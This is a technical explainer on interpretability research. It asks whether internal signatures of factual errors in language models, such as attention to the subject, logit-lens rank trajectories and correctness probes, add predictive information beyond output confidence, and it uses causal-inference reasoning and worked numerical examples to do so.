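# Output confidence as a confound in internal signatures of factual errors in language models

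## Factual recall, output confidence and the signatures in question

Language models answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually read just as fluently. Researchers report that correct answers and factual errors differ inside the model in how the answer emerges across layers, how strongly the model draws on the subject of the question, and what a small classifier can extract from the model's internal vectors. An *internal signature* is a measurable difference of this kind. These signatures interest people who want to catch errors before users see them or to understand how models store and retrieve facts.

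But a model also tends to give its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones, and anyone with access to the output probabilities can see this without examining the network's internals. An internal signature may therefore indirectly repeat what the output already shows.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". It has a subject (Australia), a relation (capital of) and a one-word answer, Canberra. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The *hidden state* $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector that the model holds for token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer adds two terms to it:

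$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from the same position and earlier ones. Attention is the only route by which information moves between positions, so whatever the model is going to use about Australia must reach the last token, "is", through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to the link from "is" back to "Australia". After the final layer $L$, an output layer $W$ converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

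$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_N^{L})$$

The softmax function makes all the scores positive and scales them to sum to one.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of how "Canberra" becomes the most probable answer. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with about 1,200 prompts for each. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

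They applied the model's output layer to the subject's hidden state, as though the intermediate layer were the final one, to find out what the state contained by then. This method, the *logit lens*, was described in 2020 by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It ranks the whole vocabulary at any layer, although the reading is only approximate, especially in early layers. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at the subject were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about it. For Australia, these would probably include Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs add most of this information.

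The model must then pick one attribute out of many. In GPT-2, the attention update to the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top-ranked token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. Attention thus extracts the word that fits the relation, rather than just copying one that is already top-ranked.

Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall. Several of the internal signatures depend on the further hypothesis that errors come from a failure at one of the steps in that account.

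### Probes and AUROC

A *correctness probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. In its simplest form it computes

$$s = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the training procedure fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known labels. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, reduces it to 16 dimensions and fits one such classifier per layer. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, a flat boundary in the vector space separates the two classes at that depth. Whether the model itself makes any use of that boundary is a separate matter.

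The usual metric for a probe or other error predictor is *AUROC*, the probability that the predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ordering, so a predictor can have a high AUROC even if its confidence is far too high throughout. *Calibration* measures whether confidence matches accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a set of answers, 70% of them are right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes AUROC from calibration.

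### Measures of output confidence

*Output confidence* is how strongly the model's output distribution favours the answer it gives. For a one-token answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ the obvious measure is the answer-token probability, $p(a \mid q)$. Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, use the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the token probabilities. A product shrinks with every extra token, so many studies take the average log-probability per token instead:

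$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Perplexity, another common name in this literature, is $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$ and puts answers in the same order, reversed.

Output entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, is computed over the whole next-token distribution and is low when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. The margin is the gap between the most probable option and the second most probable. Agreement can be measured without access to probabilities by sampling the model's answer $n$ times, grouping the answers that mean the same, and taking the largest group's share of the samples. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this method with 50 samples per question in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, and point out that a model's answers can be perfectly consistent and all wrong.

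Suppose one model gives Canberra 0.8, Sydney 0.1 and Melbourne 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with each city counting as a single token. The measures then come out as follows (natural logarithms):

| Measure | Formula | Peaked model | Flatter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | $p(a \mid q)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability per token | $\bar{\ell}$ | −0.22 | −0.92 |
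| Output entropy | $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Agreement | $\max_k n_k / n$ | about 0.80 | about 0.40 |

In this example all five point the same way, but on real answers they can disagree, partly because one answer may have several spellings. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) show a case where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral and the model spreads about half of its probability over the openings "Saint", "St" and "C". None of these openings reaches 0.25, so the most likely opening is "Mos", which begins a rival answer and has a probability of 0.31.

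### Why correct answers tend to be more probable

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, offers the informal explanation that a model produces high-probability tokens when it has the fact, and tokens with lower and more variable probabilities when it is guessing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a more exact argument based on the loss that training minimises. If a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from that answer on all such questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of that type would help. They assume that training already makes these easy improvements, and support the assumption with partial proofs and a good deal of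 data. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models (those with no training beyond predicting text) were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

Calibration by itself forces a gap between right and wrong answers. Let confidence vary over a set of questions with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let the model be calibrated. A little algebra gives

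$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{v}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

which is positive unless the model is equally confident about everything. The same assumption also forces an overlap. One in ten of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence is wrong. If its confidence spreads evenly from 0 to 1, the AUROC works out at 5/6, or about 0.83, and no better, even though the model's confidence is exactly what it ought to be.

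Most models that people use have had further training to follow instructions, which often makes them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model was poorly calibrated after preference training, while the base version was much better calibrated. However, overconfidence can raise every confidence value without changing their order, in which case the AUROC stays the same.

### How strong the link is, and how much the two groups overlap

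Output confidence is strongly linked to correctness on short factual questions. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.895 on TriviaQA and 0.706 to 0.749 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Nguyen used the average log-probability per token and reports an AUROC of roughly 0.72 to 0.83 on TriviaQA for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

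The link between output confidence and correctness appears weaker in smaller models and longer replies. In November 2026 Kazei reported that Qwen3-1.7B, tested on 784 questions, had a mean log-probability per token of about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones. These correspond to per-token probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86, and the log-probabilities of the two groups overlap heavily between −0.2 and −0.05. The averages cover whole replies, in which most words state no fact, and the incorrect group may include refusals, which this model generates with very high confidence. Both would tend to narrow the gap.

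Measuring only at the start of the answer does not always help, though. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence replies from a 9-billion-parameter model and aligned them at the answer's first token. Entropy there was higher on average for wrong replies, but the distributions for right and wrong replies overlapped substantially, and the probability of the generated token gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The models, questions and answer formats all differ from those of Cao and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the drop.

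The companies behind the largest commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so researchers have to estimate output confidence from agreement among sampled answers. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, Wang and colleagues measured a mean agreement of 0.835 for Claude Opus 4.6 and an accuracy of 48%. Agreement must therefore overlap heavily between correct and wrong answers, since the wrong ones would average about 0.68 even if every correct one had an agreement of 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports rank correlations between agreement and correctness that are positive but no higher than 0.6 in all twelve of its combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the correlation was 0.20, and 48% of the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

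By contrast, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between the confidence that models assigned to correct and incorrect answers on four-option questions. However, the scores for the four options need not add up to 100%, so they are probably not probabilities from a single output distribution. The result is therefore only loosely relevant to the measures above.

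Much of the link between output confidence and correctness seems to come from differences between questions. Zenn and Geiping tested models of up to about 8 billion parameters, mostly on reasoning and multiple-choice tests. They found that higher sequence probability often went with correctness across the questions in a dataset, but only unreliably among several responses to the same prompt. Kazei's data fit this pattern. The small Qwen model was right 62% of the time on well-known facts, with a mean log-probability of −0.120, and 33% of the time on obscure ones, with a mean of −0.149. Researchers usually look for internal signatures by comparing answers across many different questions, so they are working in the setting where confidence and correctness are most closely tied.

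Output confidence is only loosely tied to correctness, so models can make *confident errors*, wrong answers given with as much confidence as typical correct ones. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trace some of these errors to misleading associations in the training data.

### Three signatures

The *rank trajectory* is the layer-by-layer rank of the model's chosen answer in the logit-lens ordering at the last token. Researchers report that correct and wrong answers reach the top rank through different trajectories.

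Attention to the subject is the weight that the last token, "is" in the example, places on "Australia". Models reportedly attend more strongly to the subject when they go on to answer correctly.

A correctness probe is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones, using whatever features separate them. Kazei puts published accuracies at 80% to 90% but warns that a probe can reach such figures by picking up features of the question.

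A signature's AUROC means little unless it is compared with the AUROC of output confidence. On TriviaQA, perplexity alone scored above 0.85 for all seven models that Cao and colleagues tested, so a signature with an AUROC of 0.85 would have done worse than perplexity. It is not yet clear whether each signature improves a prediction of correctness that already uses the output probabilities.

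## What it means for confidence to be a confound

The *reduction claim* is that an internal signature carries no information about correctness beyond output confidence. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $C$ be the output confidence, and let $S$ be the signature, for instance how strongly the model attends to the subject. The claim then reads

$$P(Y=1 \mid C, S) = P(Y=1 \mid C)$$

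To say that confidence is a confound means that someone who already knows how confident the model was learns nothing more about correctness from the signature. The claim always concerns a particular signature, measure of confidence and set of questions. For example, a signature could add no information about correctness beyond the full next-token distribution but still add some beyond the answer-token probability, which is only one number from that distribution.

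### The premises

The argument for the reduction claim starts from the link between output confidence and correctness, which is much stronger in some models than in others. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into four-option questions and measured confidence as the rescaled probability of the chosen option. This measure predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B.

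For confidence to be a confound, the signature must also rise with it. There is good evidence of this for hidden states. Kumaran and colleagues used a linear model to predict output confidence from Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer, and it explained 58% of the variance. Much of the score of a correctness probe trained on the same states could therefore come from confidence. The evidence for attention is less direct. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that the heads in Gemma 2 2B that extract a subject's attributes attend more strongly to subjects the model knows about. The model presumably also answers questions about those subjects with more confidence.

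If both premises hold, correct and wrong answers can differ in the signature even when signature and correctness are independent at every fixed level of confidence. The law of total covariance splits the pooled link into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y \mid C)]$ is the average covariance between signature and correctness among answers of equal confidence. Under the reduction claim, it is zero. The rest of the covariance between $S$ and $Y$ is positive whenever the signature and accuracy both rise, on average, with confidence.

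### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 500 answers with high confidence, of which 90% are correct, and 500 with low confidence, of which 40% are correct. The model attends strongly to the subject in 80% of the high-confidence answers and 30% of the low-confidence ones. Within each group, the rate is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Strong attention among correct | Strong attention among wrong |
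|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 450 | 50 | 360 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Low confidence | 200 | 300 | 60 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Pooled | 650 | 350 | 420 (64.6%) | 130 (37.1%) |

Within each group, the gap in attention to the subject between correct and wrong answers is zero. When the groups are pooled, the gap is 27.5 percentage points, which for a yes-or-no signature gives an AUROC of about 0.64. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would see that the model attends more to the subject when it answers correctly, but not that this difference comes entirely from the mix of the two groups. High-confidence answers make up 69.2% of the correct answers and only 14.3% of the wrong ones, a difference of 54.9 points. Multiplying this by the 50-point difference in attention between the groups gives the pooled gap.

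The example shows that a pooled difference is compatible with the reduction claim, but not that the claim is true. The same groups could have the same overall rates of strong attention (80% and 30%) with a different split between correct and wrong answers. Suppose strong attention occurs in 378 of the 450 correct answers (84%) and 22 of the 50 wrong ones (44%) in the high-confidence group, and in 90 of 200 correct answers (45%) and 60 of 300 wrong ones (20%) in the low-confidence group. Both premises still hold, but attention now separates right from wrong answers at equal confidence. Testing the reduction claim therefore requires comparing correct and wrong answers within each group.

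### Confidence is not a confounder in the strict sense

In statistics a confounder is usually something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Hot weather confounds the link between ice-cream sales and drownings because it raises both. *Principles of confounder selection*, a guide for epidemiologists, describes two ways of choosing what to control for. Under the pretreatment criterion, researchers control for variables that precede the supposed cause. If they know the full causal diagram, they can use Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion and control for variables that block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

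Output confidence fits neither description. The model computes the output distribution last, so confidence in a token cannot have influenced the internal activity that produced that token. In a longer answer, the distribution for one token affects later activity, because the chosen token becomes part of the input. Confidence is a confound only in the looser sense that it can account for a pooled difference.

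The looser sense is enough for someone who just wants to detect errors, because the reduction claim is about prediction and doesn't depend on causal structure. But many researchers also want to know whether, say, weak attention to the subject causes errors, and then it matters a great deal how confidence came to be correlated with the signature. Quite different causal structures can produce the same data, and *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* points out that statistical association alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, a variable that lies on the path from cause to outcome.

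### Four causal structures

**A common cause.** *Familiarity → attention; familiarity → confidence; familiarity → correctness.*

Some subjects may have appeared often in the model's training data and others hardly at all. Familiarity could then raise attention, confidence and accuracy together, without any of the three affecting the others. Ferrando and colleagues provide experimental support for the effect of familiarity on attention. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a larger set of more interpretable directions, and found directions active almost exclusively on known or on unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden state at a known subject reduced later heads' attention to it, and adding the "known" direction increased it. Adding the "unknown" direction also made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all questions about unknown entities.

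A model's familiarity with a subject is only loosely related to whether it answers correctly. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Measures of how concentrated the activity was across the MLP's neurons, taken before the answer began, separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. Yet the models answered fully correctly about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, in order of size. Among those athletes, the same measures separated right from wrong answers no better than the entropy of the first answer token. Familiarity can also encourage errors. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B was correct on 5% of questions about its least popular subjects and 52% about its most popular ones, but errors based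 on a real association with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%.

If familiarity is the common cause, comparing answers of equal confidence removes only part of familiarity's influence, because confidence is an imperfect indicator of it. Suppose 500 subjects are familiar to the model and 500 are not. The model is highly confident on 80% of the familiar subjects and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, correct on 90% and 40%, and attends strongly to 80% and 30%. Within each group, confidence, correctness and attention are independent. Among the 500 high-confidence answers, strong attention occurs in 75% of the correct ones (300 of 400) and 50% of the wrong ones (50 of 100). This 25-point gap remains at equal confidence even though attention has no effect on correctness.

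Controlling for familiarity itself would close this backdoor path, but it would not be the right analysis for every question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that, in general, if one variable confounds the effect of a second, the second mediates part of the effect of the first. If attention did affect correctness, estimating that effect would require controlling for familiarity, but estimating the effect of familiarity would require leaving attention out.

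**Confidence as an effect of the mechanism.** *Attention → output distribution → correctness; output distribution → confidence.*

If strong attention retrieves the right fact, and that fact raises one token's probability above the others, the model answers correctly with high confidence. Confidence is then a by-product of the step that makes the answer correct. Holding confidence fixed limits the comparison to cases where this mechanism had about the same result, which hides some or all of the mechanism's effect.

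*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake in epidemiology, where it is called overadjustment. If the whole effect runs through one mediator, controlling for the mediator gives an estimate of exactly zero, and controlling for a consequence of the mediator removes part of the effect from the estimate. Overadjustment can also make an effect look larger. In the paper's simulation, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but it also lowered the risk by reducing smoking. Controlling for smoking removed that reduction, and the estimate rose to 13 points. Some economists call a variable like smoking in this example a "bad control", and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) sets out graphical tools for recognising one.

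The table in the worked example fits this structure. Of the answers with strong attention, 76.4% are correct (420 of 550), against 51.1% of those with weak attention (230 of 450). If attention affects correctness only through whatever sets the confidence, and nothing else influences both attention and correctness, then strengthening weak attention would raise accuracy by about 25 points. If familiarity instead explains the whole difference, strengthening attention would not change accuracy. The within-group gap is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

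Only an intervention can decide between the two readings, and there is some evidence that internal activity does drive output confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma's hidden states on questions it had answered correctly and subtracted the average for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. Because all the answers were correct, the resulting vector reflected confidence and not accuracy. They then added this vector to the hidden states on new questions, or subtracted it, a technique called activation steering. The model could abstain, and its abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The effect was largest at intermediate layers, which places a representation of confidence upstream of the output. As the model answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered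 fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The experiment does not show that the same internal activity makes answers correct.

**Confidence as a joint effect.** *Recall → confidence ← shortcut association; recall → correctness.*

A model might be confident because it recalls the fact or because of a shortcut, meaning an association between the subject and some other word, such as Australia and Sydney. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, recall succeeds on 500 and a strong shortcut exists on 500, independently of recall. The model is highly confident when at least one is present, and its answer is correct exactly when recall succeeds. A signature that measures the shortcut then can't distinguish correct from wrong answers in the pooled data, since the shortcut is strong in half of each.

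Among the 750 high-confidence answers, the shortcut is strong in half of the correct ones (250 of 500) and in all 250 wrong ones, since without recall only a strong shortcut could have made the model confident. Within this group, a weak shortcut predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. Epidemiologists call a variable with two causes, such as confidence here, a collider, and they call the link that appears between those causes when it is controlled for collider bias. In this example the shortcut has no influence on whether recall succeeds, and the two are linked only because we selected confident answers. A gap found at equal confidence may therefore be absent from the pooled data and still be a reliable warning sign among confident answers, but it does not show that the shortcut caused the errors.

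**A probe that reconstructs the output.** *Last hidden state → output distribution; last hidden state → probe score.*

Since the output layer reads only the last hidden state, a probe on that state has access to everything in the output. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$ with output vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$,

$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (w_a - w_b)^{\top} h_N^{L}$$

The difference between the logits of two given tokens is a linear function of the final hidden state, so a linear probe can reproduce exactly how strongly the model favours one over the other. The highest probability in the whole vocabulary is not a linear function of the hidden state, but a linear probe may approximate it, and a more flexible probe can get closer. Such a probe could therefore have a high AUROC for detecting errors while measuring only output confidence.

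The hidden state cannot be fully recovered from the output. Normalisation removes the vector's overall length, for example. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the extra information helps by comparing probes trained on features of the output with probes trained on the same features plus hidden states. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and by 0.006 to 0.036 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the change was between −0.003 and 0.004. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which had the largest gains on TriviaQA and PopQA, hidden states helped most with confident errors. Most of what these probes read from hidden states, but probably not quite all, was therefore already available from the output.

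### Do factuality and uncertainty arise in the same parts of the network?

If the same components produce both an answer and the model's uncertainty about it, signatures should be closely linked to confidence. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (NAACL 2025) tested this "shared circuits" hypothesis in *SCIURus*, using eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets. They had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. They used the probe's output as the measure of uncertainty instead of token probabilities, which mix doubt about the answer with doubt about its wording. Their measure is therefore a correctness probe rather than output confidence.

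They then intervened on the models in three ways. In causal tracing, they blanked out the subject, which lowers both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's score, and then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time. Under the hypothesis, each location should bring back about the same percentage of the lost probe score as of the lost probability. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. The fit was significantly better than with shuffled locations (at the 5% level) in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

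The ablation experiments switched off one attention or MLP layer at a time and tested whether accuracy and the probe's score changed by similar amounts. The changes matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but often only loosely. The median $R^2$ was 0.33, and for some combinations it was negative, which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate than assuming the two changes matched. A final experiment switched off random sets of layers and used regression to estimate how much each layer mattered for accuracy and for the probe. The two sets of estimates were related in 31 of 32 combinations, with an $R^2$ between 0.06 and 0.53.

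The overlap is clearly not an accident, but these figures still allow for substantial differences. Part of the overlap follows from the design, because the probe and the output layer both read the last hidden state, so damage earlier in the model will tend to affect both. The reduction claim has a more serious problem. Teplica and colleagues left out of the tracing analysis every question on which the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less, which excluded confident errors. In some of those errors, the probe seemed to follow the path to the model's wrong answer.

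Other work has found neurons that change a model's confidence and little else. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models from five families, up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons add to the hidden state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. This makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation scales the whole vector down and all the token scores shrink together. The distribution becomes flatter while the ranking of the tokens stays nearly the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a test of this explanation in GPT-2 Medium. Switching off the three most important entropy neurons mainly changed the entropy of the output, and in a version of the model without the normalisation, it had almost no effect on the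 loss.

The two lines of work are compatible, since an experiment that switches off whole layers cannot isolate a few neurons inside one of them. Entropy neurons still matter for comparisons at equal confidence, because if a model can retrieve a fact equally well but give it a higher or lower probability, two answers with the same confidence may not have come from equally successful retrieval.

### Three claims that often run together

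People who say that a signature "is just confidence" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No added predictive value | The signature does not improve a prediction of correctness that already uses output information | Better prediction on new questions once the signature is included |
| No separate mechanism | The same components produce the signature and the confidence | An intervention that changes one and leaves the other alone |
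| No causal role | Changing the activity behind the signature would not change whether answers are correct | An intervention on that activity that changes accuracy |

The reduction claim is that an internal signature adds no predictive value beyond confidence. The signature could still have a causal role, because a real cause of errors may act entirely through the output distribution and so stop predicting errors once confidence is fixed. A signature can also add predictive value without a causal role, as attention did in the familiarity example, where it separated correct from wrong answers at equal confidence.

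In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes predicted errors with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73 in five models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but attempts to steer the same models had a success rate of 0%. So a direction that predicts errors may not help fix them. The failure is only weak evidence against a causal role, though, because the direction a probe reads may not be the one later layers use.

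The same study found that output confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in six of seven models above 410 million parameters. The probes may still have added information, because a signature with a lower AUROC than confidence can improve predictions when combined with it. In the second version of the worked example, attention alone has an AUROC of 0.74 and confidence alone has 0.77, but a predictor that uses both reaches 0.83.

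A shared mechanism does not rule out added value either, because one mechanism can leave more information in the hidden state than a single confidence figure contains. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to rate its own confidence in words. The hidden state before the answer predicted these ratings far better than output confidence did, adding 0.27 to the $R^2$. This extra information did not help predict correctness, since a probe of the same hidden state had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for output confidence. It might help on other questions or in other models.

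Two separate mechanisms could carry the same information, so a signal that doesn't improve a prediction when added to another may still come from a different mechanism. Liang and colleagues split the last hidden state into directions that the output layer expresses strongly and those it expresses weakly. A probe on the weakly expressed part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding that part to the rest made almost no difference.

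The claim of no separate mechanism is in tension with the claim of no causal role. If the steps that retrieve the fact also set the model's confidence, then those steps help determine whether the answer is right. The evidence for shared circuits from Teplica and colleagues therefore suggests, if anything, that the activity behind some signatures does have a causal role.

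## How to compare answers at equal confidence

In the two-group example, every answer had one of two confidence levels, so it was easy to compare answers with equal confidence. Real confidence values are continuous and almost never exactly equal. Researchers therefore either group or pair answers with similar confidence, or model how correctness depends on confidence and test how much the signature adds to the prediction. Either way, they first have to choose which measure of confidence to hold equal.

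### What to hold equal

Two distributions can agree on one measure and differ widely on another. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and puts the other 0.4 on a single rival. If it instead spreads the 0.4 over forty tokens at 0.01 each, the top probability is still 0.6, but the entropy is more than three times as high:

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

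$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 40 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 3.10 \text{ bits}$$

Answers matched on top probability can still differ in entropy. A signature that merely follows entropy could then separate correct from wrong answers in the matched data and seem to add information beyond the output. Matching on entropy, in turn, can pair answers with very different top probabilities. A distribution with 0.88 on the answer and 0.01 on each of twelve other tokens has an entropy of 0.96 bits, almost the same as the 0.97 bits of a 0.6/0.4 split.

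Token probability can also be low when the model is confident in the answer. Suppose a model has to name a country and gives "USA" 0.35, "United" 0.35, "America" 0.20 and everything else 0.10. The most probable token gets only 0.35, but one country gets 0.90. If we treat the remaining 0.10 as a single alternative, the token entropy is 1.86 bits, while the entropy after adding up the wordings that mean the same is 0.47 bits. The second figure is a *semantic entropy*, which researchers usually estimate from sampled answers. If they match answers on token probability instead, they may pair this one with a real guess at 0.35, and any signature that tracks confidence in the meaning will distinguish the two. *DEEPO* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, compares token entropy with semantic entropy on the same questions and describes them as linked but not interchangeable.

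Holding the whole output distribution equal is a different test from holding only the top probability equal, and it is not always stricter, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*. A signature can carry no information given the top probability and still carry some given the full set of token scores, or the reverse. Suppose that strong attention goes with correct answers when the model answers "yes" and with wrong answers when it answers "no", in equal numbers. Attention then does not predict correctness at equal top probability, but it separates right from wrong perfectly once we also know which answer the model gave.

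The answer itself can also be a confound. In *When Thinking Hurts*, a workshop paper, Singal (2026) asked vision-language models 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was more confident in "yes" than in "no" whether or not it was right. Singal used the entropy of the answer to predict false yeses, in which the model reported an object that was not there. Over all 779 answers that were either yes or no, the AUROC was 0.392, so low entropy went with more false yeses. But only a "yes" can be a false yes, and the model's yes-answers generally had low entropy. Among the yes-answers alone, the AUROC was 0.492, about chance, though this figure is based on only 34 false yeses.

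An internal signature that responds to "yes" could also be mistaken for a signature of error, so a matched comparison should pair wrong "yes" answers with correct "yes" answers. For open questions, which have no fixed list of options, researchers can match on the type of answer, such as a date or a city, and on the relation the question asks about.

Pooling datasets can also distort the comparison. Singal added a second benchmark, on which answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662 among yes-answers. Pooling the two benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.432, lower than for either alone. A pooled AUROC also compares wrong answers from one benchmark with right answers from the other, which can reverse the ranking if the benchmark with more errors has lower entropy across its answers.

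### Bins

The simplest technique is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the signature's AUROC inside each one. To get a single figure, weight each bin $b$ by its number of correct–wrong pairs, where $n_b^{+}$ and $n_b^{-}$ are the counts of correct and wrong answers and $A_b$ is the AUROC in the bin:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b^{+} n_b^{-} A_b}{\sum_b n_b^{+} n_b^{-}}$$

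Researchers can group answers into bins by output confidence, then calculate the share of same-bin pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the signature ranks the correct answer higher. To judge whether this share differs from chance, they can shuffle the signature values among the answers within each bin, recalculate the share a few thousand times and count how often it is at least as high as the original.

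The method assumes that differences in confidence inside a bin are too small to matter, and that is often untrue. Take a calibrated model whose confidence spreads evenly, and let the signature be an exact copy of confidence, so that it adds nothing. Inside a bin of width $w$ centred on $m$, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{12\,m(1-m)}$$

| Confidence bin | AUROC of a signature that copies confidence |
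|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.67 |

Narrower bins solve the problem in the middle of the range but not at the top. Confidence has an AUROC of only 0.51 in a bin from 0.90 to 0.91, but at least two thirds in the last bin, however narrow, because the error rate falls to zero across it. This matters because the last bin contains the confident errors. Drawing the bins on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, helps because it stretches out the values near 1. Researchers should also report the AUROC of confidence inside every bin, since a signature with an AUROC of 0.65 may add nothing in a bin where confidence has 0.67.

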